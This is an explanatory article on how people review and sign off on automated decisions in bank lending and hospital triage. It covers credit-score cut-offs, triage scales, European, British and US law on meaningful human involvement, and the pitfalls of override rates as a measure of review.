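# Human sign-off on automated decisions in lending and hospital triage

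## How automated lending and triage decisions reach a human

Human sign-off is the recorded act by which a person approves, confirms or takes responsibility for a decision that software has recommended or already made. Lenders use it when a scoring program sorts loan applications, and hospitals use it when a program suggests how urgently a patient needs care. Both programs are automated decision systems, which score, rank or classify a case and then recommend or make a decision.

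The amount of work behind a sign-off varies widely, though the resulting files can look much the same. One underwriter (the employee who decides whether a lender should make a loan) may spend an hour on an applicant's payslips and then approve someone the model would have refused, while another may click "confirm" on forty automated decisions in a morning.

In automated lending and triage, a person can collect or enter the facts before the system produces its output, review the output in every case, review it only in cases the system refers, or step in at the end, when the applicant or patient objects.

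### A loan application

A hypothetical applicant asks a bank for an unsecured loan, meaning one not backed by a house or car. The first person she meets, if she meets anyone, is a front-desk employee or loan officer who helps her with the form. He does this before the system produces its output, so any mistake in what he types will affect the result. The system takes her income, housing and job from the form, and her borrowing history from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders.

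A scoring model turns these data into a number. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank supervisor's examination manual whose text dates from 2007, describes the traditional method. Statisticians take a sample of good and bad past accounts, look for characteristics that separate the two groups, such as time with the current employer and past repayment, and assign points to each possible answer. The applicant's points add up to her score. The best-known American version, the FICO score, runs from 300 to 850 in its classic form and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months.

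So far the bank has only put applicants in order. The decision comes from the cut-off, the score below which the bank will not lend. Managers choose it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad loans. This is a human judgement about all applicants at once, not a review of her case. Some banks replace the single cut-off with a referral band, a middle range of scores that sends applicants to an employee. If this bank approves at 700 and above, declines below 640, and refers everyone in between, she will reach a person with a score of 665 but probably not with 720.

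The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners of US national banks, lists four results: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. Cases with a recommendation generally go to a member of staff, so in practice the outcomes are still approve, decline and refer. The labels still matter for sign-off, because an underwriter who opens a file marked "recommended decline" sees a suggested decision before reviewing the case. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, which many managers prefer because it is cheaper, so nobody signs off on them individually. Whether human review is real is therefore a question only for the applications that staff handle. These include most secured loans, which usually get some manual attention, though standard rules govern much of that too.

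German banks often use a traffic light with the same structure, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Green means yes, red means no, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the scores but cannot decide the case when the signal is green or red. There are exceptions. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who he had assumed could never get a mortgage from his bank, until a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. The data include a drop in income, but mostly not the reason for it or the prospect that it will end. These are soft information, meaning facts about a case that are hard to put into a database, such as an explanation given in an interview.

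When the final human decision differs from the system's recommendation, it is an override. Lenders distinguish low-side overrides, which approve an applicant whom the model would decline, from high-side overrides, which decline one whom it would approve. (Turning these into a rate takes some care, since the figure depends on which cases go into the count.)

An applicant whom the bank declines automatically may ask it to review the decision. Where an employee handles these requests, a person is involved only in the cases of applicants who object.

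### An emergency patient

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency, and the triage level is the category a patient gets on arrival. About 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The index is a sequence of four questions, not software. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the questions, which are meant for an experienced nurse.

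Suppose a 60-year-old man walks in with a cough and a fever.

1. Does he need a lifesaving intervention immediately? That would make him level 1. He is breathing and talking normally, so no.
2. Is his situation high-risk, or is he confused or in severe pain or distress? That would be level 2. The nurse thinks not.
3. How many kinds of resources will he need before staff can admit or discharge him? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, and more than one gives level 3. Blood tests and a chest X-ray count as two, so he is heading for level 3.
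4. Are his vital signs dangerous? His heart rate is 112 and the adult threshold is 100, so the nurse has to reconsider whether he belongs in a more urgent level.

She has to reconsider his level, but she doesn't have to change it. The Association calls the level a "summative clinical judgment", which seems right even though the procedure looks like a flowchart.

The nurse's last step affects how long a patient waits. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, departments see the most urgent patients within minutes and often send the least urgent to a separate fast stream, while those at level 3 face extended waits. Between 50 and 70 percent of patients are assigned level 3. The nurse makes this choice within minutes of the patient's arrival and with very little information, which is why developers of decision-support software are interested in it.

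An automated triage tool takes what the nurse has entered, perhaps with the patient's earlier records, and displays a suggested level. The nurse contributes to the suggestion by taking the pulse and choosing which complaint to record, and then she accepts or changes it. She does this for every patient, whereas the bank's underwriter sees only referred applications. Patients also have something like an appeal. A patient who gets worse in the waiting room can return to the desk, and the nurse can amend his level until a clinician has evaluated him. The Association expects her to document the change in his condition, her reason for the new level and what she did about it.

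### A patient already on the ward

A deterioration alert is a warning that a patient already in hospital is likely to become seriously ill. Some alerts come from complex statistical models, but the British National Early Warning Score is simple enough to work out by hand. The Royal College of Physicians published the current version, NEWS2, in 2017. A nurse records breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each adds up to 3 points to the score, depending on how far it is from normal, and needing supplemental oxygen adds 2 more.

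For example, a woman recovering from an operation might score 2 points for breathing, 1 for pulse and 1 for temperature, a low total of 4. A registered nurse assesses her and decides whether to watch her more closely or call for help; otherwise staff repeat the measurements every four to six hours. If her readings score the same at the next round but she now needs oxygen to keep her saturation up, that adds 2 points and her total rises to 6. At 5 or more, a clinician competent in acute illness should review her urgently, and staff should repeat the measurements at least hourly in the meantime. At 7, she would need an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

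In a hospital with electronic records, software can add up the points and send the alert. The College accepts this as long as the scoring and the thresholds stay the same. One person still takes the measurements, and another answers the alert.

A credit system can decline a loan applicant with nobody present, but a hospital alert does nothing for the patient until someone acts on it. On a ward, a sign-off is therefore empty when a clinician dismisses the alert without going to the bedside. Overrides are also harder to identify. A doctor who examines the patient and decides against escalating her care has overridden the alert, but a log that records only whether care escalated will have the same entry if the doctor never saw the alert and so made no decision.

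The College also gives staff more freedom to escalate than to dismiss a high score. Anyone caring for a patient should escalate if they are worried about her, whatever the score. If the score is high, someone must still go and see the patient before anyone concludes that it was a false alarm.

### Telling a review from a signature

A sign-off is nominal if it could not, or in practice does not, change the system's result. It is substantive if the person signing examines the case and can, and sometimes does, change the result for reasons in that case. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner describes something similar to nominal sign-off, which he calls "quasi-automation": people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated process. His cases are self-driving cars, border searches and content moderation. Legal definitions are worded differently. In practice, six questions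 are mostly enough to tell nominal from substantive sign-off.

1. *Does the reviewer have information on the case?* An underwriter who sees a score and a recommendation, and nothing else, has no basis for disagreeing. She needs the application behind the score, and preferably some way to ask the applicant about it.
2. *Does she have authority to change the result?* The German front-desk employee facing a red light does not. He may study the file as carefully as he likes and his signature will still be nominal.
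3. *Does she have time?* The OCC expects banks to provide enough resources for the volume of applications they anticipate. On wards the danger is a trigger so sensitive that needless alerts overwhelm the people who must respond, a problem known as alert fatigue.
4. *Is she competent to judge?* The Royal College of Physicians ties the skills of the responder to the score, so that sicker patients get more specialised staff. A reviewer of credit decisions needs to understand lending and also what the model leaves out.
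5. *Can she disagree without penalty?* The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues who press triage nurses to downgrade patients because the department is crowded, and calls the practice dangerous. A lender could get a similar effect from a bonus scheme or from a manager who asks for an explanation of every override and never of an agreement.
6. *Is there a record of changed results, with reasons that come from the case?* The reasons matter as much as the changes. A nurse who lowers a level because there are no beds has changed the result, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the patient.

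A reviewer's ability to change a result depends on information, authority, time, competence and freedom from penalty. Only the record shows whether reviewers actually change results, and it can be hard to interpret. A reviewer who never departs from the system may be inattentive, or may have checked a run of cases in which the system was right. Telling these apart requires cases in which the system was wrong and the reviewer had the means to notice.

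### Real review and better decisions

The six questions don't cover whether the reviewer's changes are improvements. Even a genuine review can make decisions worse. Its effect depends on whether the person or the system makes better decisions in the cases where they would disagree.

| | The person would usually be right | The system would usually be right |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive sign-off | Decisions improve. An analyst learns why an applicant's income has dipped, approves the loan, and such loans tend to be repaid. | Decisions get worse. A loan officer trusts his impression of applicants over their scores, and such loans tend to default. |
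| Nominal sign-off | Avoidable errors go through with a signature on them. | A good system runs undisturbed. The signature costs some time and adds nothing to accuracy. |

The cells describe tendencies over many cases, so one loan that turns out well proves little. A strictly nominal sign-off cannot improve a decision, because it changes nothing about it. It may still mislead an applicant or a patient who believes that somebody checked.

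The FDIC, a US bank supervisor, considers properly designed models usually more reliable than subjective methods, and it warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score. It allows for business reasons, such as a temporary rise in overrides while staff get used to a new system. These are a supervisor's expectations for credit card lending, and they don't establish what happens when a particular underwriter overrides a particular model.

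Two habits of mind can distort a reviewer's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice despite other available evidence that it is wrong. It can make sign-off nominal even when the reviewer has all the powers she needs. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results, and it leads to reviews that are real but harmful. HIIG warns of both dangers where staff don't understand the system they are using. A safeguard against one habit can easily strengthen the other. For example, telling staff to challenge the software more often helps only if they challenge it in the right cases.

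### Why compare a bank with a hospital

The two settings differ in ways that should affect how people review decisions, starting with time. A lender can usually put an application aside for a day and ask for another document, while a triage nurse has minutes and other patients waiting. If reviews were nominal only in emergency departments, haste would be a plausible explanation, but it could not fully explain the pattern if reviews were nominal in banks too.

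Lending and triage also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. When a borrower defaults, the lender usually takes the loss, unless it has sold the loan, so it has a commercial reason to check whether its underwriters' overrides are sound. It has less incentive to check refusals. A creditworthy applicant who is refused goes without the loan, but the lender never finds out that it lost the interest. When a nurse puts a patient in too low a triage category, the patient waits longer for care.

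Loan records can't show how rejected applicants would have repaid, so model builders have to infer it, because lending to those applicants to find out would cost too much. Hospitals don't have quite the same gap, since a patient triaged at level 4 normally still gets seen, and staff may then discover that he was sicker than he looked. By then, though, the wait and the treatment have also affected his outcome.

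## What the law counts as real human review

European law sets extra conditions on decisions that software makes alone, which gives banks and hospitals a legal reason to involve a person. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

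This amounts to a ban with exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data also need explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, so it would be harder for a hospital to fully automate triage than for a bank to fully automate small loans.

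The scope of Article 22 therefore depends largely on the word "solely", which the GDPR does not define. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities, acting through a joint body then called the Article 29 Working Party, called for more than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Without that requirement, a lender could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to click through automated decisions. The standard is close to substantive sign-off. The EU's highest court took a different approach when it first interpreted the article.

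### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German credit bureau that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be the automated decision.

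In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was met because SCHUFA, the German credit agency, produces its scores automatically. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is insufficient. Calculating the score therefore counts as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

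The bank refused the loan, and SCHUFA argued that its score only helped prepare that decision. The judges thought accepting this argument would create a way around Article 22. An applicant could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker, and the bank generally could not provide one, because it would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

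The CJEU asked how far the outcome depended on the score, which can be judged from the pattern of results. It never examined what the bank's employees did with OQ's file. A bank that almost never approves an applicant with a bad SCHUFA score is drawing strongly on the score, whoever signs the letter. This test avoids having to prove what a reviewer was thinking, but it measures how much the bank relies on the score rather than how carefully its employees review applications. The court also set no percentage, and it accepted without testing the Wiesbaden court's statement that a bad score leads to refusal in "almost all cases".

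In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot pointed out another difficulty. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not when another bank uses it as one of several. A credit bureau has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it can't know how the buyer will use the score.

The reasoning may apply well beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner compared credit bureaus on the day of the judgment with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do preparatory work for decisions. The reasoning might also apply to a triage program whose suggestions nurses almost never change, although this extrapolates from a case about loans.

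### Germany after the judgment

The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden administrative court, which decided it on 19 November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that OQ applied for €5,000 from TeamBank, a consumer lender, in July 2018. Her score was 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", though SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. TeamBank requested a specialised SCHUFA score for every application, but argued that the score was only one factor among many, alongside checks on income and existing debts. The judges held that Article 22 applied anyway, because a lender that has a scoring model built for its own loan product is bound to give the result a lot of weight.

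The Wiesbaden court did not accept "we look at other things too" as an answer to Article 22 when the lender relied heavily enough on the score. This matters for sign-off because any lender whose staff review cases would naturally offer that defence.

A rejected applicant still has to show that reliance, though she can't see how the bank made its decision. German courts disagreed about how much she must prove. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court considered the case of a woman who had applied to several banks for loans of roughly €2,500 to €3,000 and been refused by all of them. The credit bureau said its contracts barred customers from processing the score automatically. But because lenders pay for these scores, the court presumed that they rely on them unless the bureau shows otherwise, and the bureau had offered no evidence of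 how its customers decide. The court also said it would be "highly unusual" in largely automated mass lending for anyone to look again at a refusal after a bad score. For larger loans, it thought lenders probably do treat the score as one criterion among several. It awarded her €3,000 in damages.

The court based that presumption on its general knowledge of the industry, not on data about these banks. Less than three months later, OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), a preliminary view from a higher court, took the stricter position that a claimant must explain specifically how a decision in her own case rested at least decisively on the score.

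Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a position between the two on 21 October 2026. It set aside four Dresden rulings that had ordered SCHUFA to explain its scores, because the Dresden judges had never established that any of the scores had been decisive. But it also made this easier to prove, as Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains. If an applicant shows that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that an adverse decision followed soon afterwards, the courts will presume that the score was decisive. Deutschlandfunk's *Kreditauskunft* (2026) emphasised that the burden of proof stays with the consumer, but this applies only to those two facts. Once she has proved them, SCHUFA has to show that the score was not decisive, and a bank employee's signature alone would presumably not be enough.

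The Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes this part of the rulings. She describes years in which banks sent rejected applicants to SCHUFA and SCHUFA sent them back. But she objects that the right to a detailed explanation now begins only after the harm, so people cannot check how they would be scored until they have been turned down.

The CJEU had left it to the German courts to decide whether paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and the Bayreuth court decided that it could not. Lawmakers were slower to replace it. A new paragraph, 37a, failed to pass parliament before the governing coalition collapsed, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* on the news site netzpolitik.org. It returned in a consumer credit law of 12 May 2026, most of which takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to Mittelstand Cafe's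 *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). Under the new paragraph, scores may not use age, sex, names, bank account transactions or address data, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026).

The same law gives consumers a right to a human review when a lender's creditworthiness check rests on automated data processing, as the consumer guide *Verbraucher aufgepasst* (2026) notes. The law implements Directive 2023/2225, an EU directive on consumer credit. The directive is worded more broadly than Article 22 because it applies when the assessment *involves* automated processing and omits the word "solely". A lender therefore can't avoid the review by having someone sign the refusal first. However, the applicant has to ask for the review, and it comes after the decision.

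### The British definition

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now added the missing definition to it. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

Parliament also now generally allows British lenders to make fully automated decisions, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so triage is again the harder case.

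What "meaningful" requires is mostly a matter for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), contains five criteria, which it calls non-exhaustive. The person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
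- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

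Several of the people involved in an ordinary loan application don't count as human reviewers under the law. The employee who types in the applicant's details doesn't count, because the system then makes the decision. The people who designed the system don't count either, because they did their work before this applicant applied. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose algorithm sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer complains. It concludes that the original decision had no meaningful human involvement. An underwriter who handles referred cases can count if she reviews each one before the bank applies the result. A triage nurse can also count if she checks the system's suggested triage level against the patient in front of her.

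The draft is less helpful on how much work a review takes. In its example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a human resources manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO doesn't say what the manager looked for or whether the manager could have learned of a reason for the lateness, such as a train strike. The five criteria also omit enough time for each case and freedom to disagree without penalty, both of which matter a good deal in practice.

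In 2019 the ICO already held that reviewers need confidence that nobody will punish them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*. The ICO also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't demonstrate a genuine assessment, since their decisions might in effect be solely automated. This is a better test than the rate of agreement alone, because careful reviewers who agree with the system can still show how they assessed each case. The law firm Slaughter and May observes in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that the new draft puts more emphasis than its predecessor on the reviewer's capacity. This criterion may be easy to satisfy on paper, because an organisation can document training more easily than attention.

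The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. In June, its guidance page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still presented the text as a draft that would later inform a statutory code of practice. The five criteria are the regulator's provisional reading of the definition in Article 22A, which is binding law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the product, imposing duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that qualify. Point 5 covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that ranks emergency calls. Ward deterioration alerts are not on the list, though a more complex alert system may count as high-risk because it is a medical device. A score like NEWS2, which applies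 fixed rules written by people, probably isn't AI under the Act.

An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task. This exemption resembles SCHUFA's old defence, but it does not cover any system that profiles people, and credit scoring is profiling.

Article 14 is mainly about designing systems for human oversight. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a bank or hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs.

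Neither article requires a person to examine each loan application or each patient. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, Article 14 does generally require at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. For credit and triage, it requires only that someone be able to intervene. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 while its decisions remained "solely automated" under the GDPR.

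These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The law postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A triage program may fall into both categories, so it is not entirely clear which date applies.

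In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed, separately from the AI amendments, to recast Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which full automation is allowed. A company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Many lenders could then rely on the contract exception, which would make human sign-off less important legally. The proposal still needed legislative approval when PPC Land reported on it shortly after publication.

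### Reasons and reviewable software in the United States

American federal credit law entitles a refused applicant to reasons but doesn't give her a right to have a person look at her case. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must come from the factors the scoring system scored if it rejected her, or from what the underwriter considered if she passed that stage and an underwriter then refused her.

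The duty is the same whether or not anyone signed off on the decision, so this rule gives an American lender no reason to stage a review or to hold a real one. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is similar. As Verfassungsblog notes, bureaus must disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them regardless of what a buyer does with the score, which avoids the puzzle left by the SCHUFA ruling.

American bank supervisors also tend to worry about too many overrides, and the FDIC objects to them. In 2019 the ICO instead treated constant agreement as the warning sign. Both positions are defensible, because the FDIC wants sound lending and the ICO wants to know whether a person took part.

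The rules for medical software come closer to the European approach. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In guidance last revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how developers can meet this criterion. They should describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how its logic works and how well they validated it. They should also tell the clinician about missing or unusual data for the patient.

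The FDA is reluctant to exempt software used for time-critical decisions because a clinician may not have time to check the reasoning. This makes an exemption harder to get for emergency triage software, and harder still for an alert that a patient is about to collapse. In the 2026 revision, the agency became more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the software must still meet the other criteria.

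The FDA judges the software's design and intended use, so a program can satisfy the fourth criterion even if the nurses in a particular hospital never read its explanations. A program that fails the test isn't banned, but its developer has to meet the rules for medical devices, which may include showing the FDA evidence that the program is safe and effective.

### Do these rules protect weak systems?

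Under both the GDPR and the Cures Act, human review can exempt a system from stricter rules. Meaningful human involvement takes a lender's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and software that clinicians can review is exempt from device regulation under the Cures Act. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks this is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that promising oversight anyway legitimizes systems that governments should not have adopted, since officials can answer any doubt about the software by pointing to the person who checks it.

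In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied accidents including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argued that the operators of automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system and its builders.

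Green wrote about governments and Elish mainly about aviation and nuclear power, so neither shows that the same thing happens in banks or hospitals. Elish's argument seems to fit triage better than lending. A nurse has a professional licence and puts her name to a triage level within minutes, and if the patient dies, the record will show that she accepted it, whereas a loan officer who confirms a bad refusal will rarely hear of it again. Green's first argument is an empirical claim about reviewers, so it has to be tested against experiments and workplace records. His second fits the FDA rule well, because a developer may not have to prove to the regulator that its software works if a clinician could, in theory, check it.

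The best reply to the objection that these rules legitimise nominal sign-off is that a well-made rule gives a signature no legal weight by itself. In SCHUFA, the bank's formal power to decide did not help the bureau, because the score settled the result in almost all cases. Under the British definition, too, a decision counts as automated and the safeguards apply if the human involvement isn't meaningful. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires the bank or hospital to supply the training, authority and support, so a nurse's lack of these would be evidence against her employer. Abolishing human review would hurt some applicants whose circumstances the data omit, like the parents on leave whose mortgage a German caseworker saved.

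This reply works well against the claim that review requirements are bad in principle. It describes practice less well, because it depends on somebody checking whether the human involvement was real. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. OQ waited more than seven years from her loan application to the Wiesbaden judgment. An organisation gets most of the benefits of real review from a nominal sign-off until a regulator or court investigates.

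Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the system. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions. Nothing in the SCHUFA test conflicts with his proposal. Lenders and hospitals could be asked for the same evidence, but a private bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, so a banking supervisor would probably have to approve the system instead.

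## How override rates are measured and what they miss

The override rate is the easiest candidate measure for gathering the kind of evidence Green asks for. It is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations in a stated set, and a lender or hospital can calculate it whenever its software stores both the recommendation and the final decision.

### Several rates from the same decisions

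Suppose a credit model processes 1,000 applications and recommends approving 700 and declining 300. Staff approve 30 of the 300 and decline 14 of the 700, so 716 applicants get loans. The bank could truthfully report any of these figures:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low-side override rate | 30 of the 300 applicants the model would decline | 10% |
| High-side override rate | 14 of the 700 applicants the model would approve | 2% |
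| Overall override rate | 44 of all 1,000 applications | 4.4% |
| Low-side overrides as a share of loans approved | 30 of the 716 approved loans | 4.2% |

The same 30 loans are 10% of the applicants the model rejected and 4.2% of approved loans, so a manager can quote the first figure to make the staff look independent or the second to reassure a bank examiner. The share of approved loans is useful for judging how much unusual risk the bank has taken on. It is a poor measure of review because it depends heavily on how many applicants the model approves. If the model had approved 900 and staff had again approved a tenth of the rest, low-side overrides would be about 1% of loans, even though the staff were just as willing to disagree.

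None of these rates accounts for how many cases staff reviewed. If the bank sends only 200 of the 1,000 applications to staff, and all 44 overrides come from those, then staff changed 22% of the cases they reviewed. That is the most relevant figure for judging sign-off, but some banks attach no recommendation to cases in the referral band, so staff have nothing to override. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) counts a low-side override when staff approve a referred applicant who did not meet the system's criteria. A bank that treats referrals as undecided would count none of these approvals. A figure like the 61% reported from one Chinese lender is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases it covers.

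Counting only approvals and refusals also leaves out changes to the price of a loan. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, from the compliance firm Asurity, includes decisions to set an interest rate or fee that differs from the algorithm's. An underwriter could accept every approval the model recommends and still change what half the borrowers pay.

### Two reviewers with the same rate

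Anna and Ben each review 1,000 cases and override 50, so both have an override rate of 5%. The model is wrong in 100 of each reviewer's cases.

Without a reviewer, there would have been 100 errors. Anna corrects 40 of them but overrides 10 correct decisions, for a total of 70 errors. Ben corrects only 5 and overrides 45 correct decisions, for a total of 140.

Two other rates tell them apart:

| | Anna | Ben |
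|---|---|---|
| Overrides when the model is wrong | 40 of 100 = 40% | 5 of 100 = 5% |
| Overrides when the model is right | 10 of 900 = 1.1% | 45 of 900 = 5% |

Ben is as likely to override a correct recommendation as a wrong one, so he would do as well by choosing 50 files at random to override.

If one thinks of the reviewer as a test for model errors, the top row is the test's sensitivity and the bottom row is its false alarm rate. Call them *h* (for hits) and *f*, and let *e* be the share of cases in which the model is wrong. Then:

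override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Even someone who knows *e* can't work out both *h* and *f* from the override rate. Reviewers as different as Anna and Ben can both have a 5% override rate.

A reviewer brings the final error rate below *e* only if *e* × *h* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which means more than half of her overrides must be correct. When the model is right 90% of the time, *h* must be more than nine times *f*. Anna's *h* is 36 times her *f*. When the model is right 99% of the time, *h* must be more than 99 times *f*, so reducing errors becomes much harder as the model improves.

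The override rate sets an upper limit on the share of a model's errors that reviewers can correct. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override it in 1%, they correct at most a tenth of its errors. The rate can therefore show that a review process catches very few errors, but not that it catches many.

These formulas assume that there are only two possible decisions and that every error does equal harm. Neither assumption holds in triage. A nurse can replace one wrong triage level with another, and sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room is far worse than giving someone a bed too early. If a missed emergency does 20 times the harm of a needless upgrade, a nurse who makes ten needless upgrades for every emergency she catches still does more good than harm.

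A reviewer can raise *h* by overriding more decisions indiscriminately, but *f* will rise too. The override rate therefore reflects both a reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart and their willingness to override. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Its usual measure of ability, *d′*, converts each rate to a position on a normal curve and takes the gap between them. Anna's *d′* is about 2 and Ben's is 0.

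Officers' response to a change in the software can reveal more than the override rate alone. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a government tool for detention decisions that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Its advice became much harsher, while the people in custody presumably stayed much the same. If officers had judged each case on its merits, they should have started overriding detention recommendations far more often. They became only slightly more likely to do so, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release. Officers may have become stricter for other reasons at the same time, but this is still better evidence of deference than any single override rate.

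An average override rate can also hide who benefits from the overrides. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges and risk scores, describes how judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A lender could have the same pattern with an unremarkable overall rate, and would only notice by calculating the rate for each group.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

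To calculate *h* and *f*, a lender has to know when the model was wrong. It mostly doesn't, because a refused loan can never default, a problem known as selective outcomes. In the example of 1,000 applications, the bank will eventually learn whether the 716 approved borrowers repay. It won't learn whether the 270 applicants refused by both the model and the staff would have repaid, or the 14 refused only by the staff. Each of those 14 high-side overrides may have prevented a default or turned away a good customer.

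The 30 low-side overrides do produce results, but comparing them with the other 686 loans would be unfair because these borrowers had worse scores. A better comparison is with the number of defaults the model predicts at their scores. If it predicts six defaults among the 30 and only three happen, the staff either chose well or were lucky. Even this comparison is unreliable, because the lender has few past loans at those scores to base the prediction on. The FDIC warns that managers' overrides can also seriously compromise later attempts to validate a model, which makes sense if staff picked the loans below the cut-off by hand.

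Randomly assigning cases makes it much easier to compare reviewers. An underwriter who gets self-employed applicants will have different results from one who gets civil servants, even if the two are equally skilled. Random assignment makes the groups of applicants alike on average, so differences in results come from the underwriters.

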